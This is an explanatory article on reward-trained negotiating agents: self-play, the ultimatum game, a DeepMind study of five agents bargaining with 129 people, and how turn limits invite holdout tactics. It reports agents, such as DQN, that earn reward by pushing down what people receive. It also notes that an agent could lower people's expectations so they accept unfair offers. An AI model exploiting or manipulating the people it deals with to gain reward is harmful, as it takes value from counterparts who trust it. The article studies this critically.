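# Reward-trained agents and the people they deal with: performance against behaviour people accept

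## Why earning the most reward is not the same as dealing well with people

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions which brought more reward become more likely. Researchers have used it to build programs that play chess, Go and poker at a superhuman level. They have also used it to build negotiators, which make, accept and reject offers on behalf of a person or firm, called the principal. The obvious reward for a negotiator is what its principal gets from the deal.

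A negotiating program that earns plenty of reward in training can still deal badly with people. Sometimes it has learned to make offers that people refuse, so it loses deals and earns little. Sometimes people do accept its offers, and it earns a lot because it has learned where they give way and takes more from them than they would concede to one another. The first problem is a mistake about people, and the second is exploitation of them. The two look alike to the person negotiating with the program, but the principal, the party it negotiates for, gains when the mistake is corrected and loses when the exploitation ends.

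### Policies, counterparts and self-play

An agent is a program that chooses actions in an interaction. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose them, and training changes that rule. For example, a negotiating agent's policy gives the probability of each possible reply after any history of offers that the negotiation's rules allow.

How much a policy earns depends on the counterpart, the person or program on the other side. A policy of demanding nine-tenths of everything does very well against someone who always gives in but very badly against someone who never does. A claim about an agent's competence therefore means little unless we know who the counterpart was.

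An agent earns an average reward of u₁(π₁, π₂) when it follows policy π₁ and its counterpart follows π₂. A best response to π₂ is a policy π₁ that maximises this reward. Two policies form an equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so that neither side gains by changing alone. Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) build their negotiating agents on these textbook definitions in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*.

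Training requires a counterpart, usually for millions of rounds. Self-play supplies one by pairing the agent with copies of itself, which need only computing time and improve as the agent does. But the agent learns to do well against those copies without training with anyone else. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, point out that even two runs of the same self-play program, differing only in their random starting numbers, can produce agents that do dramatically worse with each other than with their own copies.

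### Why self-play is safe in chess

This drawback hardly matters in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other side's loss (u₁ + u₂ = 0). Chess and two-player poker are examples.

Suppose an agent and its copy have reached an equilibrium in such a game, worth v to the agent. The copy is playing its best response. Because every point for the copy is a point off the agent, the copy's best response is also the policy that hurts the agent most. Any other counterpart must therefore leave the agent with v or more:

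u₁(π₁*, π₂) ≥ v for every possible π₂,

where π₁* is the agent's equilibrium policy. MacQueen and Wright credit the result to John von Neumann's work of 1928. It needs no assumption about who the counterpart is or whether that counterpart is sensible. In a balanced game, where v is zero, the agent will not lose on average to anyone.

The guarantee is only a minimum. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy plays each move a third of the time, so it only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, although playing paper would win every round. Still, a minimum that holds against any opponent is a strong result for a program trained only against itself.

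### The bargaining problem

Negotiation is a general-sum game, which means that the payoffs don't have to add up to zero or any other fixed total. Both sides can gain from a deal, but they must agree on how to divide the gain, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. When two sides divide ten points, each extra point for one is a point less for the other, but their payoffs add up to ten if they reach a deal and to zero if they don't.

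Two formulas help in judging outcomes. Joint welfare is the sum of what the two sides get:

W = u₁ + u₂.

The Nash product takes each side's gain over what it would have had without a deal, written d₁ and d₂, and multiplies the gains:

N = (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

If two sides have ten points to divide and each gets nothing without a deal, a 9–1 split and a 5–5 split both add up to a joint welfare of 10, but their Nash products are 9 and 25. The product is high only when both sides gain, so it is lower for the lopsided deal even though the sum is the same. The two measures can also rank deals in opposite orders when the sides value things differently. A deal worth 12 to one side and 2 to the other has a higher sum than a deal worth 6 to each (14 against 12) but a lower product (24 against 36).

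The zero-sum argument relies on the counterpart's best response being the worst thing that can happen to the agent, as it is in a zero-sum game. This is far from true in bargaining, where a counterpart who refuses a deal when accepting is its best response hurts both sides. The agent's equilibrium policy offers no protection against such a refusal.

Bargaining also has many equilibria, and people may expect a different one than the agent does. MacQueen and Wright show the difficulty with a simple game in which the players' interests don't conflict. Two players each choose a or b, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Always playing a is a perfect policy against a copy of itself, and so is always playing b. But if an agent that always plays a is paired with one that always plays b, both get 0, even though each earned the maximum reward in training.

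In bargaining, the players also disagree about which equilibrium they would like, even though each wants an agreement. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem as one with several equilibria where no other outcome would help one side without hurting the other, and where the two sides prefer different equilibria.

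In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue that in games involving cooperation, self-play cannot guarantee good results with people, even with infinite computing power, because there may be any number of conventions for cooperating and people use only a few of them. They give the example of an agent that learned to communicate only with copies of itself, which would almost certainly not arrive at English.

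Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory and depend on one another's support. In the *no-press* version, players cannot talk and must signal through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned this version by self-play with no human examples. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game it settled into a style of play radically unlike that of agents trained on human games. A single human-style agent among DORA agents lost by a wide margin, and a single DORA agent among human-style agents did no better than average. The human-style players were programs, so this is indirect evidence about people, but the asymmetry is what one would expect if each group had its own equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues later got much better results with people by using human-regularised training, which penalises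 a policy for moving away from a model of how people play.

Self-play agents can succeed without the guarantee of the zero-sum theorem. They have beaten professionals at six-player poker, where the theorem does not apply either. MacQueen and Wright explain this by saying that multiplayer poker is close to a set of adversarial two-player contests, but bargaining does not have that structure.

### The ultimatum game on ten points

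The ultimatum game is the smallest negotiation that shows all of this. A proposer makes a single offer to share ten points with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the points as proposed. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Even this game has many equilibria. If the responder refuses anything below 5, the proposer's best offer is 5, and a responder who is offered 5 gains nothing by changing the threshold. The same reasoning works for a threshold of 2 or 7. Game theorists usually choose among these equilibria by reasoning backwards from the last move. A responder who cares only about points will take 1 over 0, so the proposer should offer 1.

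Self-play can reach the same outcome without any reasoning. The copy acting as responder gets a reward for accepting 1 and nothing for refusing, so it becomes more likely to accept. The proposer then earns more from lower offers, so offers fall. Against a copy that accepts anything, offering 1 earns 9, the most any policy could earn. Training can instead stall at a higher offer if proposals of 1 become rare before the responder has learned to accept them.

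In this table, the responder is a person, and the acceptance rates are made up for illustration. The agent's expected earnings are what it keeps if the person accepts, multiplied by the chance of acceptance. The last two columns apply the formulas for joint welfare and the Nash product to the two sides' expected points.

| Offer | Agent keeps | People who accept (illustrative) | Agent expects | Person expects | Joint welfare | Nash product |
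|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 20% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 40% | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 7 | 65% | 4.55 | 1.95 | 6.5 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 6 | 90% | 5.4 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 19.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 98% | 4.9 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 24.0 |

The offer that earned 9 in training earns 1.8 here. The best offer is 4, which earns three times as much.

Real people behave broadly like this. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40.4% of the money on average and responders refused 16.2% of offers. Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, summarise several such pooled analyses, in which the most common offer is half, fewer than 4% of offers are a tenth or less, and the refusal rate falls roughly in a straight line from very high at the lowest offers to very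 low at an even split. Oosterbeek and colleagues report a common interpretation, that responders would rather lose some money than accept unfair treatment.

Those pooled averages do not give an acceptance rate for each offer. Two small, specialised studies do, so they are a useful comparison for the invented figures. The expected earnings here are calculated from the studies' rates.

| Offer (of 10) | Illustrative: accept / agent expects | *Moral Emotions and Social Economic Games in Paranoia*: accept / agent expects | *Lower dorsal striatum activation in association with neuroticism*: accept / agent expects |
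|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% / 1.8 | 27.3% / 2.46 | 11.9% / 1.07 |
| 2 | 40% / 3.2 | 38.2% / 3.06 | 24.2% / 1.94 |
| 3 | 65% / 4.55 | 58.2% / 4.08 | 43.3% / 3.03 |
| 4 | 90% / 5.4 | 81.3% / 4.88 | no figure |
| 5 | 98% / 4.9 | 98.9% / 4.94 | 94.9% / 4.75 |

Neither study is a good guide to people in general. The paranoia study, for example, averages over conditions that varied who had contributed more to the pot. But offering 1 is a bad policy by a wide margin on every set of rates. It is much less certain whether 4 beats 5, because 5 comes out slightly ahead on the paranoia study's figures.

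Offering 4 keeps 6 points and offering 5 keeps 5, so 4 earns more only if its acceptance rate is above five-sixths (about 83%) of the rate for 5. That ratio is 92% with the illustrative rates and 82% in the paranoia study, so 4 earns more in the first case and 5 in the second. In *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2020) used around 20,000 classroom observations of bargaining and trading and found that people accept equal splits more often, and more quickly, than slightly unequal ones. Acceptance therefore does drop just below half, and the size of the drop determines which offer earns more.

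The drop can vary. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders' behaviour differed between regions, and that people refused less often when more money was at stake. An agent that has learned the right offer for one group or deal size may make the wrong offer for another.

### A mistake about people, and a price

At the illustrative rates given earlier, each one-point increase in the agent's offer from 1 to 4 raises expected earnings for both sides. Over that range, the agent's rise from 1.8 to 5.4 and the person's from 0.2 to 3.6. An agent that offers 1 has misjudged how people will respond. Correcting that mistake benefits the principal too, so nobody has to decide how much the person's interests are worth.

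From 4 to 5, the agent gives up half a point and the person gains 1.3. Joint welfare and the Nash product both rise, but the principal is worse off, and knowing more about people would not change that. This is the only step with a trade-off between performance and how the agent treats the person.

A decent offer is not always a sacrifice. A self-play agent that offers 1 point and tries to keep 9 earns an average of only 1.8 points with people. A builder may suppose that making it behave acceptably would lose nearly half of its 9 points, but any change in its earnings with people should be measured from 1.8.

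Exploitation means earning more through a counterpart's predictable weakness or a gap in the rules, so a trade-off alone is not exploitation. The useful comparison is with what people concede to one another. Human proposers offer about 4 on average, so an agent that offers 4 is unremarkable, and wishing it were more generous does not imply that it is exploiting anyone.

In Schank and Miller's summary, the average offer is 41.5% of the pot, while the average responder would accept as little as 27.1%. People mostly don't exploit this gap, but an agent rewarded for finding the lowest offer that pays has no reason to hold back. Responders vary widely, so an agent that offered everyone 3 would lose a fair number of deals. However, anything that makes people more compliant makes the gap easier to exploit.

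Dealing with a machine may be one such thing. *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate With Humans?*, a review of negotiating programs tested with people, cites an experiment by Sanfey in which people refused unfair offers from other people significantly more often than unfair offers from a computer. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that people facing a program accept 85% of offers of 3, 95% of offers of 4 and still 98% of offers of 5. Offering 3 now earns 5.95, against 5.7 for offering 4 and 4.9 for offering 5. The best response is now below what people ordinarily offer one another because people are more forgiving of software.

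The example also shows why the two faults need different fixes. An agent that is mistaken about people needs a better model of them. Replacing the compliant copy with something that refuses as people do, while keeping the same reward, raises the agent's offers. An exploitative agent with a better model of people will exploit them more precisely, so either the reward has to change or something has to limit what the agent may do with that model. The example uses invented numbers, but Li and colleagues found the same danger when they paid people to bargain with their agents. The agent with the highest earnings got them by pushing down what people received.

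### Predictable, accepted and fair

The review of negotiating programs lists several competing measures of a good negotiator, including its own payoff, the combined payoff and the share of negotiations that end in a deal, without choosing between them. Besides reward, a helpful target for builders is human-compatible behaviour, which means that people can anticipate what the agent will do, will make agreements with it, and would deal with it again. The definition combines these conditions because none of them is enough alone.

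People may reject an agent's offers even when they can predict them. An agent that always offers 1 is completely predictable, but at the illustrative rates, four in five people refuse its offer.

People may accept unfair offers because the alternative is nothing, because the offer came from a computer, or because experience has taught them to expect no better. *Expect the Worst! Expectations and Social Interactive Decision Making* reports a small experiment in which participants refused more unfair offers when they had higher expectations of the people making them. An agent that deals with the same public for long enough might therefore raise its acceptance rate by lowering people's expectations, without making its offers any fairer. A high acceptance rate also does not show whether people would come back, and most ultimatum experiments cannot test this because they consist of a single round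 between strangers.

Generous offers are also poor evidence that a proposer is fair-minded. *Social preferences across different populations* notes that fear of refusal could explain them just as well. The agent that offers 4 in the worked example has no concern for fairness in its reward. It offers 4 because that earns the most reward, and it would offer less if a lower offer earned more.

Fairness does not guarantee agreement. Stastny and colleagues describe two firms that train their negotiators separately, each with a defensible idea of fairness. One firm's agent aims for the largest joint welfare, while the other's aims to do as well as possible for whichever side comes off worse. When the two sides value the possible deals differently, these aims can favour different deals. If each agent accepts only the deal that best meets its own aim, they may fail to reach one.

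## A measured case: five trained agents and 129 people

Researchers at Google DeepMind and two universities measured how negotiating agents trained without human data fare with people. In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, first posted in 2023 and revised in March 2026, 129 paid participants bargained with five trained agents. Another 217 people bargained with one another under the same rules, which gives a record of what people concede to each other.

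### The rules of Deal or No Deal

The participants played Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and basketballs. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Every kind of item is worth something to at least one player, and at least one kind is worth something to both.

The players take turns proposing a split, for up to ten turns, five each. A player can accept the other's latest proposal instead of making a new one, so the ninth turn is the last on which a player can make a proposal that could be accepted. If they reach no deal, both get zero.

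Suppose the pool holds one book, two hats and three basketballs. Ann values the book at 4, each hat at 3 and the basketballs at nothing. Ben values the book at 1, the hats at nothing and each basketball at 3. If Ann takes the book and the hats and Ben takes the basketballs, she gets 10 and he gets 9. If they take three items each, with Ann getting the book, a hat and a basketball, she gets 7 and he gets 6. The total depends on whether each discovers what the other wants, and an agent that demands items it has no use for can lower the total without raising its own score. But when both players have identical values, any point one gains comes from the other.

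The game is too large to solve exactly. The researchers estimated that the first player could face about 13 trillion different situations, based on 142 possible sets of values and an average of 23.5 legal actions per turn.

### Training against a growing library

One of the five agents, DQN, was trained by plain self-play. DQN stands for deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that in training it sometimes acts at random to discover alternatives. It was rewarded only for its own points. The researchers trained several kinds of self-play agent and kept this one because it earned the most.

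The other four agents came from policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that trains each new policy against a library of earlier ones. It works like this:

1. Start the library with a single policy, such as making legal moves at random.
2. Play the policies in the library against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to give each policy in the library a probability.
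4. Train a new policy to earn as much as it can against counterparts drawn with those probabilities, and add it to the library.
5. Return to step 2.

The counterparts stay fixed during step 4, so the new policy has a stable target, whereas in self-play the counterpart changes as fast as the agent does. The first new policy learns to take advantage of a random negotiator. The next may have to deal with both the random negotiator and that first policy. After 15 to 20 rounds, an agent has trained against a variety of bargaining habits, but only those of other programs.

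The rule used in step 3 decides which habits the agent meets most often. The simplest rule gives every policy the same probability. Another uses a *correlated equilibrium*, which is a distribution μ over pairs of policies. If a mediator drew a pair from μ and privately recommended one policy to each player, neither player could gain by ignoring the recommendation. There are usually many such equilibria, and the "maximum Gini" rule chooses the one that spreads its probability most widely, by maximising 1 − Σμ², where the sum runs over all pairs of policies. A "coarse" correlated equilibrium only requires that neither player would gain by opting out before hearing the recommendation.

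Li and colleagues also invented rules that choose the mixture with the highest Nash product. These accounted for five of the six best rules in Colored Trails, a trading game that the researchers tested only with programs. None of the agents tested with people used these rules, although two used the Nash product as the quantity to maximise in their search.

### How an agent searches before it moves

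On its turn, an agent knows the pool, its own values and the offers so far. It does not know the other side's values or policy. The PSRO agents handle both unknowns with a search that runs 300 imagined continuations of the game. Each continuation has four steps:

1. A neural network guesses the other side's values from what the agent has seen.
2. Given those values and the other side's moves so far, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the other side is following each policy in the library. The program draws one policy accordingly.
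3. The program plays the game forward, with the drawn policy moving for the other side.
4. When the imagined game ends, or reaches a situation new to the search, the program credits the result to each move the agent made along the way. In a new situation, a second network estimates what the result would have been.

For the agent's own moves in step 3, the program picks the move *a* with the highest score

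Q(a) + c × P(a) × √n / (n_a + 1),

where Q(a) is the average result of that move so far, P(a) is the probability that a third network gives it, n is the number of visits to the situation, n_a is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have worked and the second favours promising moves that the search has rarely tried. The search then recommends the move it tried most often.

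Search gave the training step stronger policies than ordinary reinforcement learning did. A DQN agent without search failed to match the searching agents against a self-play counterpart, even after 20,000 training games.

Even when the counterpart is a person, the search assumes that they follow one of the policies in the library, with the same probabilities as in training. The person's offers can shift the agent's belief from one library policy to another, but the agent cannot conclude that the person follows none of them.

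### Choosing five agents out of 113

The researchers trained 112 PSRO agents and added DQN. They simulated games between every pair, with a coin toss deciding who moved first, and used the results to choose agents for the human study.

To find competitive agents, the researchers computed an equilibrium of this 113-agent game and ranked the agents by how much they earned against it. DQN and two PSRO agents, Comp1 and Comp2, ranked highest under almost every method of computing the equilibrium. To find a cooperative agent, the researchers replaced each agent's own payoff with the pair's joint welfare or Nash product and repeated the ranking, which usually put Coop first. Fair ranked first for leaving the smallest gap between the two sides' payoffs. These labels therefore describe how the agents behaved with other programs, and Fair's name does not reflect any person's judgment.

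| Agent | Counterparts in training | What it maximises | How it moves in the human study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Copies of itself | Its own points | Takes the action with the highest estimate |
| Comp1 | Maximum Gini correlated equilibrium | Its own points, less half of any shortfall against the other side | Draws a policy from its library each turn |
| Comp2 | Coarse version of the same | Its own points | Draws a policy from its library each turn |
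| Coop | Equal probabilities | The Nash product | Searches afresh each turn |
| Fair | Maximum Gini correlated equilibrium | The Nash product | Searches afresh each turn |

The penalty in Comp1's objective comes from economists' models of inequity aversion, but it applies only when Comp1 gets less than the other side, not when it gets more.

The two competitive PSRO agents differ from Coop and Fair in both what they maximise and how they choose moves, so either difference could explain a gap between the pairs. Coop and Fair differ from each other only in the counterparts they trained with.

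### What the agents and the people earned

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. To take part, people had to answer four questions about the rules correctly, and 71.4% did. They received $2.50 plus 10 cents for each point. Those in the agent group played each of the five agents once, in random order, and those in the human group played five different people. Every game had a 120-second limit.

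The table gives average points per game, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The Nash products are recalculated from the averages, with zero as the value of no deal.

| Counterpart | Agent earned | Person earned | Nash product | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.50 [5.93, 7.06] | 5.86 [5.37, 6.40] | 38.1 | 6.18 [5.82, 6.56] |
| Comp1 | 5.49 [4.87, 6.11] | 5.14 [4.56, 5.63] | 28.2 | 5.30 [4.93, 5.76] |
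| Comp2 | 5.54 [4.96, 6.10] | 6.00 [5.49, 6.55] | 33.2 | 5.76 [5.33, 6.12] |
| Coop | 6.17 [5.66, 6.64] | 6.71 [6.23, 7.20] | 41.4 | 6.44 [6.11, 6.75] |
| Fair | 5.98 [5.44, 6.49] | 7.39 [6.89, 7.87] | 44.2 | 6.69 [6.34, 7.01] |
| Another person | – | 6.93 [6.72, 7.14] | 48.0 | 6.93 [6.72, 7.14] |

The recalculated products are all within about 0.12 of those in the published table. The paper's text gives Comp2's product as 28.10, but its table gives 33.13. The recalculation confirms the table's figure, and 28.10 is Comp1's product.

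People earned about a point less per game with DQN than with other people, and the intervals are far enough apart that chance is an unlikely explanation. They earned slightly more with Fair than with other people, but those intervals overlap.

Li and colleagues conclude that Fair achieves joint welfare comparable to that of two people. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, the study's 2025 conference version by Li, Lanctot and colleagues, extends the claim to the Nash product. The welfare figures are close, at 6.69 for Fair and 6.93 for two people, with overlapping intervals. Fair's Nash product is 44.2, about 8% below the 48.0 for two people. Most of that shortfall comes from a smaller total rather than an uneven split, because dividing the same total equally would raise Fair's product only to 44.7.

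Negotiations failed in 21 of 547 finished games with agents (3.8%) and in 1 of 483 between people (0.2%). The researchers give the 21 failures only as a total for all five agents, each of which finished about 109 games. If all 21 failures were Comp1's, its successful deals were worth about 6.8 points to it and 6.4 to the person, not far below what people get from each other. Comp1 would then be making reasonable deals but too few of them. If the failures were spread evenly across the agents, Comp1's deals themselves were poor.

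### The games that ran out of time

Those agreement rates exclude every game that reached the 120-second limit before a deal or a tenth turn, which was 15.2% of games with agents and 6.3% of games between people. These games also ended without a deal, and counting them lowers the agreement rate to about 82% with agents and 93.5% between people.

Excluding the timed-out games also affects the comparison of earnings. If each of those games was worth zero to both sides and the time-outs were spread evenly over the agents, the average of the two sides' earnings would fall to 5.7 with Fair and 6.5 between people, and the two would no longer look comparable. People would earn about 6.3 with Fair, slightly less than with one another.

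Much of the difference in time-outs could come from a delay the researchers added rather than from the agents' policies. Each agent had to wait about 10 seconds before every move, so an agent that used all five of its turns spent about 50 of the 120 seconds waiting. Whatever the cause, the published averages describe only negotiations that finished, so an agent that often ran out of time would look better in them than it did to the people facing it.

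### Did DQN exploit people?

Li and colleagues write that DQN earned its high return by "aggressively reducing the human reward" and that it was "possibly" playing a less human-compatible policy. In their conclusion, they state without this qualification that DQN exploits humans most.

The comparison between DQN and Fair gives the strongest case for exploitation. DQN earned 0.52 points more than Fair, and people earned 1.53 points less against it. The people's loss is well supported, with a rough 95% interval of 0.8 to 2.2 points if the estimates are treated as independent. The same calculation for DQN's gain gives an interval from −0.25 to 1.3, so the study does not establish that DQN out-earned Fair. DQN's interval also overlaps Coop's. Comparing the agents within each participant might be more precise, since everyone was due to play all five, but establishing a half-point gap would probably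 still require a larger sample.

People conceded an average of 6.93 points to another person and 6.50 to DQN, so DQN did slightly worse than a human negotiator. It also left its counterparts about a point worse off than a human negotiator would have. Together, the two sides scored about 1.5 points less per game than two people would have. On these averages, DQN looks more like a wasteful negotiator than one that gains at other people's expense.

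DQN may still have exploited people. An average could combine hard bargains in some games with failures in others. Final scores also don't show how the agent got its points, for instance by holding out until the last turns or by repeating a demand until the person gave in. The researchers released the complete move-by-move records, which could be used to check this.

The paper says the competitive PSRO agents "seem to do the same", but without overly exploiting people. This fairly describes Comp2, which left people with 6.00 points. But Comp1 left them with 5.14, less than any other agent, and gained little by it.

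The study provides less evidence about the other parts of human-compatible behaviour. It shows how often people made agreements with the agents, but not whether they could anticipate the agents' moves or would have chosen to deal with them again. The researchers asked participants for open-ended feedback after the last game but report none of it. The stakes were also small. Someone who turned down a deal worth 3 points gave up 30 cents, and the ultimatum experiments suggest people refuse less often when more money is at stake.

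### Success with agents did not carry over to people

The researchers chose Comp1 and Comp2 because they earned so much against other programs. Against people, both earned less than Coop and Fair. The next table shows what each agent earned against people and against each of the five agents, including a copy of itself.

| Agent | Against DQN | Against Comp1 | Against Comp2 | Against Coop | Against Fair | Against people |
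|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.85 | 4.98 | 5.02 | 7.05 | 6.96 | 6.50 |
| Comp1 | 3.75 | 4.97 | 4.66 | 7.19 | 6.70 | 5.49 |
| Comp2 | 3.20 | 5.30 | 5.04 | 6.84 | 6.86 | 5.54 |
| Coop | 5.63 | 4.43 | 4.32 | 6.67 | 6.64 | 6.17 |
| Fair | 5.47 | 4.43 | 4.19 | 6.59 | 6.52 | 5.98 |

Against four of the five programs, both competitive PSRO agents, Comp1 and Comp2, earned more than both Coop and Fair. Someone choosing an agent on those results would have picked one of those two. But the competitive agents left people worse off without earning more from them, and probably earned less. The differences in earnings with people are again small relative to their intervals, so it is safer to conclude that the advantage disappeared than that it reversed.

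DQN is the one program against which Coop and Fair came out ahead, and by a wide margin. Comp1 and DQN together earned only 8.73 points when they met, and Comp2 and DQN only 8.22, which suggests that many of those games ended with no deal. A plausible explanation is that demanding a lot works against counterparts that give way, as Coop and Fair do, and fails against those that don't. People may resemble DQN in this respect. This is a guess based on only five agents and a pattern noticed afterwards, but it suggests that builders should test against at least one stubborn program from outside the training library.

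DQN earned 6.50 with people, compared with 4.85 with its own copy. In the ultimatum game, an agent trained on a compliant copy overestimates what it will earn from people. Here, DQN's copy was evidently not compliant, and the self-play score underestimated what DQN would earn from people. When people replaced copies, the Nash product rose from 23.5 to 38.1 for DQN but fell from 44.5 to 41.4 for Coop. Li and colleagues suggest that Coop may have learned conventions that only other agents shared.

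The paper offers two possible reasons why Fair adapted well to different counterparts. Its training gave substantial probability to many policies, and its search maximised the Nash product instead of its own points. Neither explains why Fair should do better than Coop, because Coop's search also maximised the Nash product and its training spread probability over the library as evenly as possible. The two agents' results with people are close enough that there may be no real difference between them.

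Each of the five agents also came from a single training run, and another run of the same method might have behaved differently. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Wellman, 2024), a later paper by two of the study's researchers, addresses this problem. It proposes training each method repeatedly from different random starting numbers and testing the resulting agents against one another, so that the comparison depends less on luck in any one run. The human study did not repeat training in this way, so its 129 participants can show how people fared with this DQN agent and this Fair agent, but not how they would fare with self-play or PSRO agents in general.

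## Checking what the rules of the negotiation invite

DQN's published scores do not show whether it held out until the last turns or wore people down with repeated demands. A builder can often predict tactics like these before training begins, because they depend on the rules of the negotiation, known as its protocol. Four questions bring out most of what a protocol makes profitable:

1. Who makes the last offer that the other side can still answer? Count the turns, and check whether accepting an offer uses one up.
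2. Can either side walk away, and what does each get if it does? When leaving pays nothing, a counterpart who cares only about points will take almost anything at the end.
3. Do statements bind the side that makes them? If only the final deal counts, an agent can say anything on the way to it.
4. What can the agent do without penalty? Candidates include delay, repetition, false claims and deals that leave the other side worse off than no deal.

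Training makes a tactic more common if it wins concessions from the training partner, whether or not people would put up with it.

### Working back from the last offer

Backward induction means reasoning backward from the last move, as in the ultimatum game. In a longer game, the answer for each turn helps work out the turn before. For example, two players who care only about points might play a ten-turn game to divide ten points, with neither getting any unless they reach a deal. The first player moves on odd turns and the second on even turns.

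On turn 10, the second player can accept the latest offer or make a new one that nobody can answer. This makes turn 9 an ultimatum game in which the first player can offer 1 and keep 9.

On turn 8, the second player proposes, but the first player can get 9 by refusing and waiting one more turn. It will refuse anything less, so the second player cannot expect more than 1. On turn 7, the first player can demand 9, because the second player gains nothing by refusing. Neither player loses anything by waiting, so the same argument applies to every earlier turn, and the first player has the full advantage of the last offer as early as turn 1.

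The first player earns 9 whether it settles on turn 1 or turn 9, so its reward gives it no reason to settle early. Waiting may also be easier to learn, because a demand for 9 on turn 1 works only if the counterpart can see nine turns ahead. On turn 9, the counterpart only has to prefer 1 point to none.

The argument depends on whether accepting an offer uses a turn. If the first player could accept an offer made on turn 10 without needing another turn, the advantage would switch to the second player. OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games for research, includes bargaining over a pool of items with hidden values in its catalogue, *Available games*. Hagan (2026), in *Extensive-Form Regret Minimization for Negotiation Games*, describes how a small version of Deal or No Deal works in OpenSpiel code. In that version, as in the study with people, a player accepts instead of making a counter-offer,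 so with a limit of ten turns the last offer anyone can accept comes on turn 9.

Hagan also computed policies for shorter games, using an algorithm that shifts towards actions that would have done better. The first player dominated the two-turn game and the second player dominated the three-turn game, as backward induction predicts. It also predicts an advantage for the first player in the four-turn game, but that game was roughly balanced. Hagan attributes the balance to the players having equal numbers of turns, but they also have equal numbers in the two-turn game. Perhaps the longer game let the algorithm settle into a different equilibrium. Counting turns shows which player could have the advantage, and a short simulation is worth running to check whether agents learn to use it.

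Two games with the same name can also have different rules. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version with books, hats and balls. In that version, players may leave with nothing after the tenth turn, but the game does not have to end there. This means that no player is guaranteed the last offer, or can formally walk away from a stubborn counterpart before that point.

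### Why people seldom bargain this way

Backward induction assumes that the second player will accept 1 point on the last turn. People often refuse such offers in the ultimatum game, which changes the reasoning for every earlier turn.

Suppose the second player is a person who responds to the final offer at the illustrative rates used earlier. The best offer on turn 9 is then 4, worth an average of 5.4 points to the first player and 3.6 to the person. The person would refuse such an offer one time in ten, so both sides would do better by agreeing to a 6–4 split on turn 8. The person's willingness to refuse reduces the first player's advantage from 9–1 to 6–4.

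The assumption that both players know what each deal is worth to the other also fails in most negotiations, so people have to use the early turns to find out. The 5,808 human negotiations that Lewis and colleagues collected averaged 6.6 turns, and 80.1% ended in a deal. An agent that makes no serious offer until turn 9 would leave a person with little information for longer than these negotiations lasted on average.

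### Drawing the turn limit at random

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, ran into the last-offer problem when they trained agents to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. With a fixed limit of ten turns, the first agent could wait until turn 9 and make a lopsided offer that the other had no choice but to accept. To prevent this, the researchers drew a new limit for each game, between 4 and 10 turns, from a truncated Poisson distribution with a mean of 7.

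A short calculation shows why this helps. Let V(t) be what a player can expect from making an offer on turn t, and s(t) the chance that the game continues long enough for the other side to answer. The proposer must offer the other side as much as it would expect from refusing, which is V(t+1). So

V(t) = s(t) × (10 − V(t+1)).

An offer on turn 10 is worthless, so V(10) = 0. With a fixed limit, s(t) is 1 on every earlier turn and V(t) alternates between 10 and 0. The values below are for the random limit, assuming a mean of 7 before truncation and allowing fractions of a point.

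| Turn | Chance that the other side can answer | Points the proposer can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 41% | 4.1 |
| 8 | 57% | 3.3 |
| 7 | 67% | 4.5 |
| 6 | 75% | 4.2 |
| 5 | 82% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 89% | 4.6 |
| 3 | 100% | 5.4 |
| 2 | 100% | 4.6 |
| 1 | 100% | 5.4 |

The predicted split is about 5.4 to 4.6. Delay is still free up to turn 3 but risky from turn 4 onwards.

The agents behaved much as this predicts. Self-interested agents that could exchange both proposals and free messages used 10.0 turns on average under the fixed limit and 3.43 under the random one. Their joint welfare rose from 76% of the maximum under the fixed limit to 87% under the random one. Cao and colleagues found that the two sides' shares were roughly equal when the agents could exchange only proposals under the random limit.

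The random limit does not stop an agent from taking advantage of a generous counterpart. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained a self-interested agent with a community of ten agents, some of which were rewarded for joint welfare. When the self-interested agent could tell which counterpart it faced, it earned 95% to 100% of the maximum from the cooperative ones.

Random turn limits also make cooperative negotiators do worse. Two agents trained to maximise joint welfare, which could communicate only through proposals, reached 96% of the maximum with ten full turns but 93% with a random limit. People who need time to work out what the other side wants might also lose deals to an early cut-off, although Cao and colleagues did not test their agents with people.

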